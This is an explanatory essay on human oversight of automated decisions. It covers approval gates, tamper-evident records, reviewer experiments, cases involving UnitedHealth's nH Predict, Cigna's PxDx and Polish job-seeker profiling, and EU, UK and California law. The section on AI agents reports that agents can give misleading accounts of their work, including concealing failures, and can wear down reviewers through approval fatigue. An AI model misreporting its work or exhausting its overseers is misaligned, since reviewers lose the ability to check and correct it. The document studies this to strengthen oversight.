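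People inside the company can usually bypass an approval check. An engineer may hold an administrator's password that skips it, or reviewers may share a login that their manager also knows. The company can reduce these risks by giving each reviewer a personal signing key on a device that only she holds, so that nobody else can produce her approval. But whoever runs the servers can still rewrite the program that checks for the signature, unless someone outside the company also has to approve changes to it.

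A gate also can't stop actions taken outside the software. The director can still post a dismissal letter, though the courier's account would stay open and the mismatch would be awkward to explain. An AI developer is better placed to block the release of a model's weights, because releasing them means copying files. It could set up its storage so that exporting those files takes two credentials, one held by the safety reviewer.

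To test a gate, somebody from outside should watch an engineer with full privileges try to push a dismissal through without a sign-off.

### A record the organisation cannot alter

An overruling may not show up in ordinary staff records, for example if the manager reassigns the reviewer's file. A good record would contain the recommendation, the information on the reviewer's screen, her decision and reasons, and whatever anyone did with the file afterwards, including every handoff between people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar record for AI systems, which runs from the source data through the decision to its effects and has an entry for every handoff between AI agents.

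Companies have their own reasons to keep such records. The law firm DLA Piper advises them to record and analyse overrides, so that they can use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and models. But if a company can edit its records, they are weak evidence against it.

A well-known technique makes edits to the record detectable. Software computes a short fingerprint of each entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an entry from March changes its fingerprint and every later one. Each evening the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a union or a regulator. To check the record, the outsider recomputes all the fingerprints and compares them with the ones it received. The outsider doesn't need to see anything about the couriers until there is a reason to check.

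This can't reveal that an entry was false from the start or was never made. Missing entries are less likely if the gate itself records every request for a sign-off. If the company then took a file to five reviewers and only the fifth approved it, the record would show the four earlier refusals.

### Decisions that take seconds

Many automated decisions leave no time for any of this. A bank has to accept or decline a card payment while the customer stands at the till, so no overseer can spend 45 minutes on it. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that extreme time pressure can remove an overseer's causal power, for instance when the option to override lasts a split second.

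Fewer decisions are like this than it may seem, because often only one step is urgent. Suppose the delivery company's system detects that a stranger has logged in to a courier's account. Locking the account is urgent because the stranger might otherwise steal a van full of parcels, but dismissing the courier for sharing his password can wait a week.

For the urgent step, the overseer can approve limits in advance. She might let the system lock accounts by itself on three conditions: no lock lasts more than 24 hours, it locks at most 20 accounts a day, and the company pays couriers for lost shifts. The gate enforces the first two, so a 21st lock or a longer one needs her approval. Even if every lock were a mistake, couriers would lose at most 140 days of work a week, all of them paid. She can also refuse to approve the limits, and that refusal needs the same eight conditions as a refusal to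 dismiss somebody.

The reviewer gives up judgement about the individual. Laux gives the example of a fraud threshold for card payments. People decide where to set it, and afterwards every payment above it fails without anyone considering it. A reviewer who approved a limit of 20 locks never opens the file where she would have seen the tower blocks. All 20 locks could fall on couriers in one badly mapped district and still be within the rules.

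Limits also have to be set on things that software can measure. A program can count hours and accounts, but it can't easily follow an instruction to spare couriers for whom a lost shift would be a disaster.

Some methods keep a person involved in the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe one in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the machine acts alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, having people choose from such a set made the combined decisions more accurate. The method helps only if the machine correctly identifies the doubtful cases and those cases can wait for a person.

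Limits tend to grow, too. A manager who wants 40 locks a day can ask for 25 in January and 30 in March, and each increase will look small. The reviewer can resist this more easily if the limits expire every three months and the system loses its permission to lock anything unless she renews it.

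## How organisations weaken oversight while keeping the reviewer

A company never has to overrule a reviewer who approves everything, so a written promise not to reverse her refusals doesn't constrain it if she misses bad outputs or is afraid to reject them.

A reviewer stops a bad output only if she notices that it is bad, then refuses it, and the refusal stands. The chance of all three is a product:

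P(stopped) = P(notices) × P(refuses, having noticed) × P(refusal stands)

Suppose a reviewer at the delivery company notices half of the bad dismissals and refuses to approve 40 percent of those, and the company overrules half of her refusals. She stops 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent, of the bad dismissals. Making her refusals binding raises the last factor to 1 and doubles the result to 20 percent. If she notices only one bad dismissal in twenty, the same change raises the share she stops from 1 percent to 2 percent.

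Automation bias makes a reviewer less likely to notice the system's errors. A heavy workload does too, because she has no time to look. Pressure from the organisation makes her less likely to object to the errors she does notice. To an outsider, automation bias and pressure look the same, because both produce a long list of approvals. Better training or a better screen might help with automation bias, but neither will help a reviewer who expects to lose her job for disagreeing.

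### Experiments on reviewers

Much of the early evidence came from people recruited online. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial. People who saw a risk-assessment program's advice still predicted less accurately than the program did alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the program's. Using the program also led them to rate black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. The participants were laypeople, so professionals might have done better.

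The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money, then used the results to train programs that predicted who would do well. Each professional then made twelve choices between two of these "applicants", and earned more if the chosen applicant had added up more sums or repaid more.

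About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the discriminatory program, they favoured men and also turned against Italian applicants. The fair program removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap.

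Even when the program graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion (disregarding a machine's advice) rather than automation bias (following it uncritically). They also found that people overrode the fair program partly to suit their own preferences.

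For anyone who relies on reviewers, this is in one way worse than automation bias. These professionals often overrode the machine, so a company counting overrides would have concluded that its oversight was working, but the overrides didn't target the discriminatory recommendations. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The task was artificial, though, because the professionals judged strangers on six characteristics and couldn't phone anyone or ask for another document.

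The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and said they would put the company's interests before their own view of what was fair if the two conflicted. Thirteen volunteers are too few to establish how common this attitude is, but someone who holds it will seldom use a veto against their employer, even a binding one. The participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they rarely learned whether past decisions had turned out well.

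Without that feedback, trust may grow unchecked. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much its record justifies. Each uneventful week makes the reviewer a little more confident, and serious errors may be too rare to correct her confidence before one does real damage.

### When the AI carries out the whole task

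The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study judged one recommendation at a time. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps and uses other software, gives its reviewer far more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make effective oversight harder and wear down the skills it needs. Their position paper collects other people's research, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own reports.

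Suppose the delivery company replaces its scoring program with an agent that investigates the fraud itself. The agent fetches the courier's location data, compares it with the parcels, writes to some customers and drafts the dismissal letter. Along the way it sends the reviewer 30 requests for permission. If she has 45 minutes for the file, she has 90 seconds per request. By the time the dismissal request arrives, she has approved 29 others that were probably harmless, such as opening a spreadsheet. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when repeated requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

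The reviewer also sees less of the evidence. To know whether satellite positioning is poor around the tower blocks, she now relies on a check the agent may or may not have made at, say, step 11. She could go back and look, but the agent's plans, reasoning and exchanges with other software are long, scattered and quick to change. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it can be practically impossible to find out why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their work, including ones that conceal failures.

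Experienced people take shortcuts too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are sensible ways to save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

Over months, the reviewer may lose the ability to do the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. A successor who has only read the agent's summaries may lack the knowledge that a reviewer gains by investigating a hundred frauds herself. Mitchell and colleagues add that because developers train models partly on human feedback, careless approvals could teach later models to produce work that reviewers carelessly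 approve.

Making the reviewer's refusal binding does little to prevent any of this. It would stop the dismissal if the reviewer refused the thirtieth request, but fatigue and lost practice make the reviewer less likely to refuse.

### When refusing costs more than approving

Organisations can produce the same effect without a complicated machine by requiring a report for every refusal but not for approvals. Sterz and colleagues warn about this practice. If the report takes ten minutes and a reviewer at the delivery company rejects 20 of her 120 weekly files, she spends more than three hours a week writing reports that a colleague who approves everything doesn't have to write. The manager doesn't have to pressure anybody, and can defend the rule as good record-keeping.

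*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions. Requiring some participants to correct the errors they found, rather than only flag them, reduced their engagement and made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants' attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, with sceptics catching errors more reliably than enthusiasts. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect.

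Automation bias and the way an organisation arranges the work are not fully separate causes of weak oversight, since the arrangement affects how far reviewers defer to the machine. This is a problem for rules that treat automation bias as a failing of the individual, because an employer could warn its reviewers about the bias and still set a quota that leaves them no time to resist it. The AI Act mentions the bias explicitly, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses.

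Experiments can measure the effect of a burden, but they can't easily reproduce the fear of losing a job. The best evidence about that fear comes from court files and journalism.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In the United States, many older people receive Medicare, their public health insurance, through private insurers' plans, called Medicare Advantage plans. The insurer may pay for a patient to recover in a nursing home after leaving hospital. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays for UnitedHealth and other insurers. Its program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay, based on what happened to similar patients.

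The health news outlet STAT investigated these predictions in 2023. Its first story, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT*, describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day.

According to its summary of the series in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, STAT later reported that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who strayed from the projections risked dismissal. If a coordinator had 100 patients with the same prediction as Walter, their projected stays would total 1,660 days, and the margin would be under 17 days. One patient who needed three extra weeks would exceed that margin unless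 others went home early.

Patients and their families sued in November 2023. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, their complaint alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model, whether or not patients needed more care. The complaint cites STAT for this, so it doesn't independently confirm STAT's reporting.

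UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. According to its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists judging by its examples, may approve further care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that the care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians. Only these physicians can deny care, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the program to help plan discharges and choose dates for reviewing a stay.

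Even if this account is accurate, the target can still influence which cases are reviewed. A physician may judge each case independently, but the coordinator decides which cases reach the physician, and when. A coordinator who has to keep her patients' stays close to the projections has a reason to refer a patient she would otherwise have approved.

A judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth in February 2025, because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let two contract claims proceed. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also covers the records of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board. It cites a 2024 Senate investigation which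 found that the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase alone doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed, since naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) took the matter up again in July, writing to UnitedHealthcare that documents it had obtained indicated that insurers sought ways to deny increasing shares of this expensive care. UnitedHealth Group repeated its denials in the lawsuit in September, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. Under the timetable Elkins (2026) set in May in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification. The case should be ready for trial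 in December 2027.

A binding refusal might not have helped, because by the company's own description, a coordinator who thought a patient needed another week could already approve it without asking anyone. If the allegations are true, she had the authority but was afraid to use it. Several employees evidently noticed the problem, because STAT reported that they had objected to the technology usurping their medical discretion. They lacked job protection and a manager who didn't count the days of care they approved.

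### Cigna's bulk refusals

Cigna, another large American insurer, used a simpler system called PxDx. It compared the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis and set aside claims where the two didn't match Cigna's list. A company doctor then signed the refusals.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The claims took 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, equivalent to about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

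Cigna disputes this, describing PxDx as a simple sorting tool that helps pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It says nobody goes without care because of the review, which happens after treatment. That does make the decisions less urgent, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. Cigna's response also doesn't explain what a doctor could have contributed in 1.2 seconds.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California on 24 July 2023 (Georgetown Law litigation tracker, *Declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices*). The patients allege that Cigna broke its promise to have a doctor judge whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed, but no court has yet decided whether the patients are right.

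A doctor who signs in batches without opening a file may have ordinary automation bias, but there is no way to tell, because the process never had her make a judgement that the bias could affect. Making refusals binding, so that no Cigna executive could reverse a doctor who declined to sign, would have achieved almost nothing, because the doctors had no occasion to decide whether to sign.

Patients' appeals didn't make up for the missing review either. In Medicare Advantage, for example, patients sought reconsideration of fewer than one in ten refused requests in 2022. An insurer whose reviewers miss every mistake will therefore learn about only a small share of them from appeals.

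### Poland's profiled job seekers

An adviser at a Polish employment office asked the job seeker a set of questions, typed in the answers, and could then change the category the computer assigned. The third of the three categories mattered most because people in it qualified for very little help.

Advisers changed the result in about 0.6 percent of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system. A low rate doesn't prove that the review failed, since advisers would also change very little if the computer were nearly always right. But if it put 10 percent of people in the wrong category, the advisers fixed at most about 6 percent of its mistakes, even if every change was a correction. Judging an override rate therefore requires an independent estimate of how often the computer is wrong.

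Panoptykon describes the same kind of workload and pressure from above as the EDPS. It also reports that some advisers seem to have regarded the computer's result as more objective than their own opinion. The 0.6 percent figure doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

A rule making the adviser's choice final would have helped some job seekers, because it would have lifted the ban in offices where the manager had forbidden changes. It would not have helped those whose adviser believed the computer or had too little time to question it. Outsiders eventually stopped the system. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the legal basis for collecting the job seekers' data, on grounds unrelated to the advisers' judgement, and the government scrapped the profiling in 2019.

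### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, who had run the 2019 experiments with Chen, went on to argue that governments should stop treating human oversight as their main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some forbid decisions by software alone, some insist that the official keeps discretion, and others demand that a human's contribution be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

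1. These policies let governments use risky or controversial algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't do what the policies ask. They don't reliably tell good advice from bad, and they often make matters worse when they depart from it.
3. The condition therefore doesn't remove the risks that made it necessary.
4. But it does make the algorithm look safe. That helps an agency to adopt a flawed system, and lets the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when the system causes harm.

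Green concludes that human oversight policies cause harm as well as failing to prevent it, because some systems might never have been approved for use without the reassurance of a human reviewer.

The fourth premise has support outside government. Cigna's doctors signed the refusals, so officially each of them judged tens or hundreds of patients a minute. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions for responsibility, a doctor in that position could hardly deserve the blame, because she knew nothing about the case. Mitchell and colleagues find the same pattern in AI agents. They write that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that almost all of it currently falls to users, who are urged in the products to double-check everything but not given the means to do so.

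A promise of human review can also work against the organisation that makes it. UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the judge dismissed every claim that did not rest on that statement. Without it, the plaintiffs might have had no case left. Even so, it took patients years of litigation just to obtain a court order for the documents.

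Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. The experiments support it for people as they usually work, under time pressure, with thin information and little feedback, but offer much weaker support for it as a claim about what people can do. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that reviewers did worse when correcting errors took more work, which suggests that organisations can also help them do better. Mitchell and colleagues accept most of Green's evidence but draw a different conclusion. They want developers to build in pauses at important moments and help reviewers keep track of what an agent is doing. They want deployers to rotate reviewers before their attention fails, teach them to recognise fatigue, and give them enough practice to keep their skills. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that reviewers justify decisions in their own words, which would at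 least make approvals take some effort too.

These are reasonable proposals, but supporters of better-designed review still have to show that it works outside a laboratory, under an employer that doesn't want it to. A company under pressure to cut costs can copy the pauses and the training while keeping its quota. Much of Green's case still holds if people are able to review effectively but organisations seldom let them.

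Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which moves the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency must show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and, if it plans to rely on human reviewers, provide evidence that they can do what it expects of them. The public can then examine these justifications, and the agency can't proceed without approval through a democratic process.

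Green's proposal would have caught some of the failures. Anyone who asked Cigna for the average time per refusal would have learned enough to reject the arrangement, even without understanding automation bias. The Polish government would have had to explain why advisers almost never disagreed with the computer, or test for this before extending the system nationwide. But Green wrote about public agencies, so for private insurers a regulator would have to take the public's place.

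Institutional oversight can also miss problems because it judges a system in advance and in general. A regulator might approve nH Predict as a planning aid, with every safeguard in place, and a manager could introduce a 1 percent target for staff the following spring. Repeated checks would help, especially if they covered staff targets and dismissals as well as the software. An approved system will still make mistakes about individuals, which nobody will catch without reviewing their files.

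## What current laws require of deployers

Legislatures in Europe and North America already require a person to review some decisions about individuals. If the manager at the delivery company reverses the reviewer's refusal and dismisses the courier over the eleven parcels, whether he has broken the law depends on whom the law binds, what it requires of the reviewer, and whether it lets the company overrule her. Lawmakers have written a great deal about the reviewer's abilities but very little about her manager, so these laws may mostly secure a person's power over the machine and seldom forbid the organisation to overrule that person. Seven sets of rules, from the EU, the UK, California, Canada and New York, provide a test of this hypothesis.

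### The AI Act

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it (Article 14), and the deployer to appoint those people (Article 26). Software that helps decide whom to dismiss is on the Act's high-risk list, so both articles apply to the delivery company's system.

Article 14(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider to enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

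- (a) Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. The reviewer should be able to find out that the system handles addresses near tower blocks badly.
- (b) Stay aware of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. She should know what a fraud score of 91 means, and what it doesn't.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
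- (e) Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The reviewer used the fourth power when she rejected the recommendation. All five powers concern her dealings with the system, not with her manager. A provider could do little more, since it designs the software but not its customer's chain of command. A product can satisfy the whole list even if it has a second button that lets the manager reverse the reviewer's decision.

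Any protection against the manager would have to come from the rules for deployers. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The protection this gives depends largely on the meaning of "authority", which the article does not define.

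On a narrow reading, the reviewer needs authority only over the system, which is the power described in Article 14(4)(d). The delivery company has then complied, because the reviewer rejected the output, the software applied her decision, and the company afterwards made a decision of its own. On a broad reading, she never had the authority to reverse the output, because a manager can cancel her decision with one click and the output takes effect anyway. The Act's stated purpose favours the broad reading. Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a refusal doesn't reduce those risks if management ignores it.

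The narrow reading fits the rest of the text better, though, because the drafters said so explicitly when they wanted a human's decision to bind the deployer, and they did not say so for ordinary overseers. For example, they required a two-person check on biometric identification, and they required police to stop a facial recognition search of recorded footage if an outside authority refuses permission.

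Article 26(3) also supports the manager's position. It preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities", and organising a company includes deciding who can reverse whose decisions. But the deployer has this freedom for the purpose of implementing the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. A company that arranged its staff so that no refusal ever stood would be using the freedom to defeat those measures, whereas a single reversal, with reasons, would be much harder to challenge.

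The reviewer's refusal could still have a legal effect under Article 26(5), which requires a deployer to suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A written warning from the reviewer that the system keeps mistaking tower blocks for fraud could give the deployer such a reason, and a suspension would protect every courier at once. But the deployer makes that judgement, so her warning mainly prevents it from claiming that it didn't know. Suspending the system also wouldn't undo a dismissal that the manager had already signed.

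These duties do not yet bind the delivery company. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

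Some systems may stay exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the delivery company bought its program in 2026 and the provider does not substantially modify it, the company may never have to give its reviewer the authority that Article 26 requires.

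### GDPR Article 22 and the token human

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or a similarly serious effect, such as losing a job. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

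The article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so its safeguards don't apply if a person takes part in the decision. A company could therefore try to avoid the rule by paying somebody to click "approve".

European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap with guidelines against token human involvement. The guidelines require the person to have both the authority and the ability to change the decision, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola judgments. A decision with only token human involvement is still "solely" automated, so Article 22 applies to it.

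The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023, in three linked judgments about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. On paper, Uber's drivers had better protection than the delivery company's courier, because either of Uber's two reviewers could block the closure of an account. BDK Advokati notes that internal protocols also required the reviewers to look at facts beyond the software's fraud signal. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, the court had no examples or figures showing that Uber's risk team in Kraków had contacted drivers after a temporary block and decided their cases on the basis of a conversation. The reviewers' power to block a closure did not help Uber in three of the four cases, because nobody could show that they had used it.

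In the Ola case, the drivers had asked how the company calculated their "fraud probability score" and earnings profile, and how it allocated journeys. The court held that the answer had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the judgment. The judgments also covered automated decisions other than dismissals. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud among the processes that the court counted.

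Treating a score as a decision matters for human oversight because the legal test then applies when the score is produced, not only when someone acts on it. Biber also discusses Schufa, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders and landlords. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the delivery company's fraud score might fall under Article 22 even though a reviewer must approve each dismissal, if the approvals depend heavily on the score.

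The Amsterdam court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of the software's logic covers only fully automated decisions, so a company that can show its human review was genuine has less to explain about the software that advised the reviewer. Metikoš criticises this and points out that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. Metikoš also warned that the AI Act, then still a draft, would not close this gap. Article 86 of the final version includes a right to an explanation for many decisions based on high-risk systems.

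None of this helps a courier if the reviewer refuses to approve the dismissal the machine recommended, but a manager reads her reasons, disagrees and dismisses the courier anyway. A human has then made the decision, probably with more thought than goes into most approvals, and that meaningful human involvement keeps the case outside Article 22. The courier might still have a claim if the manager reverses refusals without looking at them, because the machine's recommendation would then have determined the outcome.

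Regulators tend to pursue simpler cases. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly 825 million euros because some of its account suspensions and closures involved no human, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority, CNIL. Uber says its policies include human review, and it plans to appeal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

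The EU does not appear to have amended Article 22 of the GDPR since the Amsterdam judgments. The 2026 omnibus changed the AI Act but not Article 22. In a separate bill of November 2025, the European Commission proposed to let companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. That would make it easier to automate dismissals, but it would not close the gap, because the new wording also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

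### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept a near-copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which contains the new articles, puts the regulators' test into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

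The definition is stricter than the word "solely" suggests, but it now matters less. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, describing the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Solely automated decisions remain restricted if they use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation may let software make most other decisions, provided the organisation informs the person, hears their objections, offers human intervention and allows them to contest the result.

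Data protection law would therefore allow a British delivery company to let the software dismiss the courier and involve a human only if he complained. The decision would already have taken effect by then, so the overseer would no longer be a gate, and hardly even a switch. The reviewer who handled his complaint could tell the company to take him back, but Article 22C doesn't oblige the company to comply.

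Article 22D also lets a minister decide, by regulations that Parliament must approve, which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A minister could use this power either to rule out or to accept batch approvals like those Cigna's doctors gave.

The Act has a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore isn't entirely automated if an officer could have rejected it, even if the officer never looked at it. For a police force or an ordinary company, it matters whether the human contributed anything.

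The ICO's guidance addresses the relationship between a reviewer and her employer more directly than the legislation does. In 2019 the ICO wrote that reviewers need the authority to override an AI system's output, and the confidence that nobody will penalise them for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The ICO also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have assessed its outputs.

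The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 likewise requires reviewers to have real authority to challenge or override the system. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Even an organisation that follows all this advice doesn't have to treat its reviewer's refusal as final.

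### California on discipline and dismissal

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It applies to private employers and most public ones from 1 July 2027. Its definition of an automated decision system includes statistical scores as well as AI, so the delivery company's program would qualify.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids an employer to rely solely on such a system when disciplining or dismissing someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must direct a human to corroborate the decision. Section 1522(c), which has no equivalent in the European rules, forbids the employer to use the output to make the decision if the employer can't corroborate the output or the reviewer has concluded that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".

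Here the law does limit what an organisation may do after a reviewer disagrees with the system's finding. Suppose the courier works in Los Angeles and the reviewer concludes that the fraud finding is misleading because of the tower blocks. Under section 1522(c), her manager can no longer use the system's recommendation against the courier, even if he thinks she is wrong, so the usual one-click reversal would be illegal.

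Her power is still narrower than a veto over the dismissal. The law stops the company from using the output, and the company can still dismiss the courier on other grounds. Most employees in California work "at will", meaning that the employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. A director could also open the courier's raw location records and draw the same mistaken conclusion as the software. Those records went into the system and did not come out of it, so they might not count as its output. (If the case reaches court, the employer has to prove that it complied, which makes an invented reason riskier.)

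The reviewer's conclusion must also be about the output. If she agrees that the courier marked the parcels wrongly but thinks dismissal is too harsh, she hasn't found the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, and the company may still dismiss the courier.

The statute does little to ensure that the reviewer is a good one. It requires "a human" but sets no conditions about training, time or independence, so the manager who wants the dismissal could do the review himself. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft required the reviewer to investigate independently. The final version requires only corroboration, and lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) compares this to checking a machine's homework with the machine's own numbers. A reviewer who only confirmed that the courier's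 phone was two streets away would have corroborated the output without finding the mistake.

The statute also leaves open whether an employer may give the same output to a second reviewer after the first has rejected it. It refers to "the human reviewer", in the singular, which suggests that one rejection is enough, though a company with several reviewers would probably argue otherwise. The ban on retaliation covers employees who help to enforce the law "in any manner", so it might protect a reviewer who rejects an output, but it seems to have been written for dismissed workers.

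The law may not protect app-based drivers. It covers employees, and Californian voters decided in 2020 to treat most app-based drivers as independent contractors. The earlier draft covered "deactivation", the platforms' word for closing a worker's account, but the final rules on human review mention only discipline and termination, although the section on enforcement still mentions deactivation. Employees can also lose the law's protection if their union explicitly waives it in a collective agreement that provides other protection from algorithmic management.

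### California on medical care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs how health insurers use software when deciding whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

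An older provision in the same part of California's health law bars anyone without such a licence from denying care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's finance director therefore can't turn a doctor's approval into a refusal, but can pay for treatment that the doctor thought unnecessary. Like the rules on institutional review boards, this provision requires a specialist's agreement only for the step that may hurt somebody.

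SB 1120 reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed clinicians, so a manager without a licence cannot refuse care on that ground. But the insurer chooses which clinicians to employ, and if a reviewing physician wants to approve three more weeks of care, it may be able to pass the file to a licensed medical director who refuses. The insurer can also refuse on grounds other than medical necessity, for example because the patient's plan excludes the treatment.

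The duty to consider the individual patient is demanding, and bulk refusals like Cigna's would be hard to reconcile with it. A state law like this one would probably not help UnitedHealth's patients in the nH Predict case, because federal Medicare law has displaced most of their claims.

### Government agencies in Canada and New York

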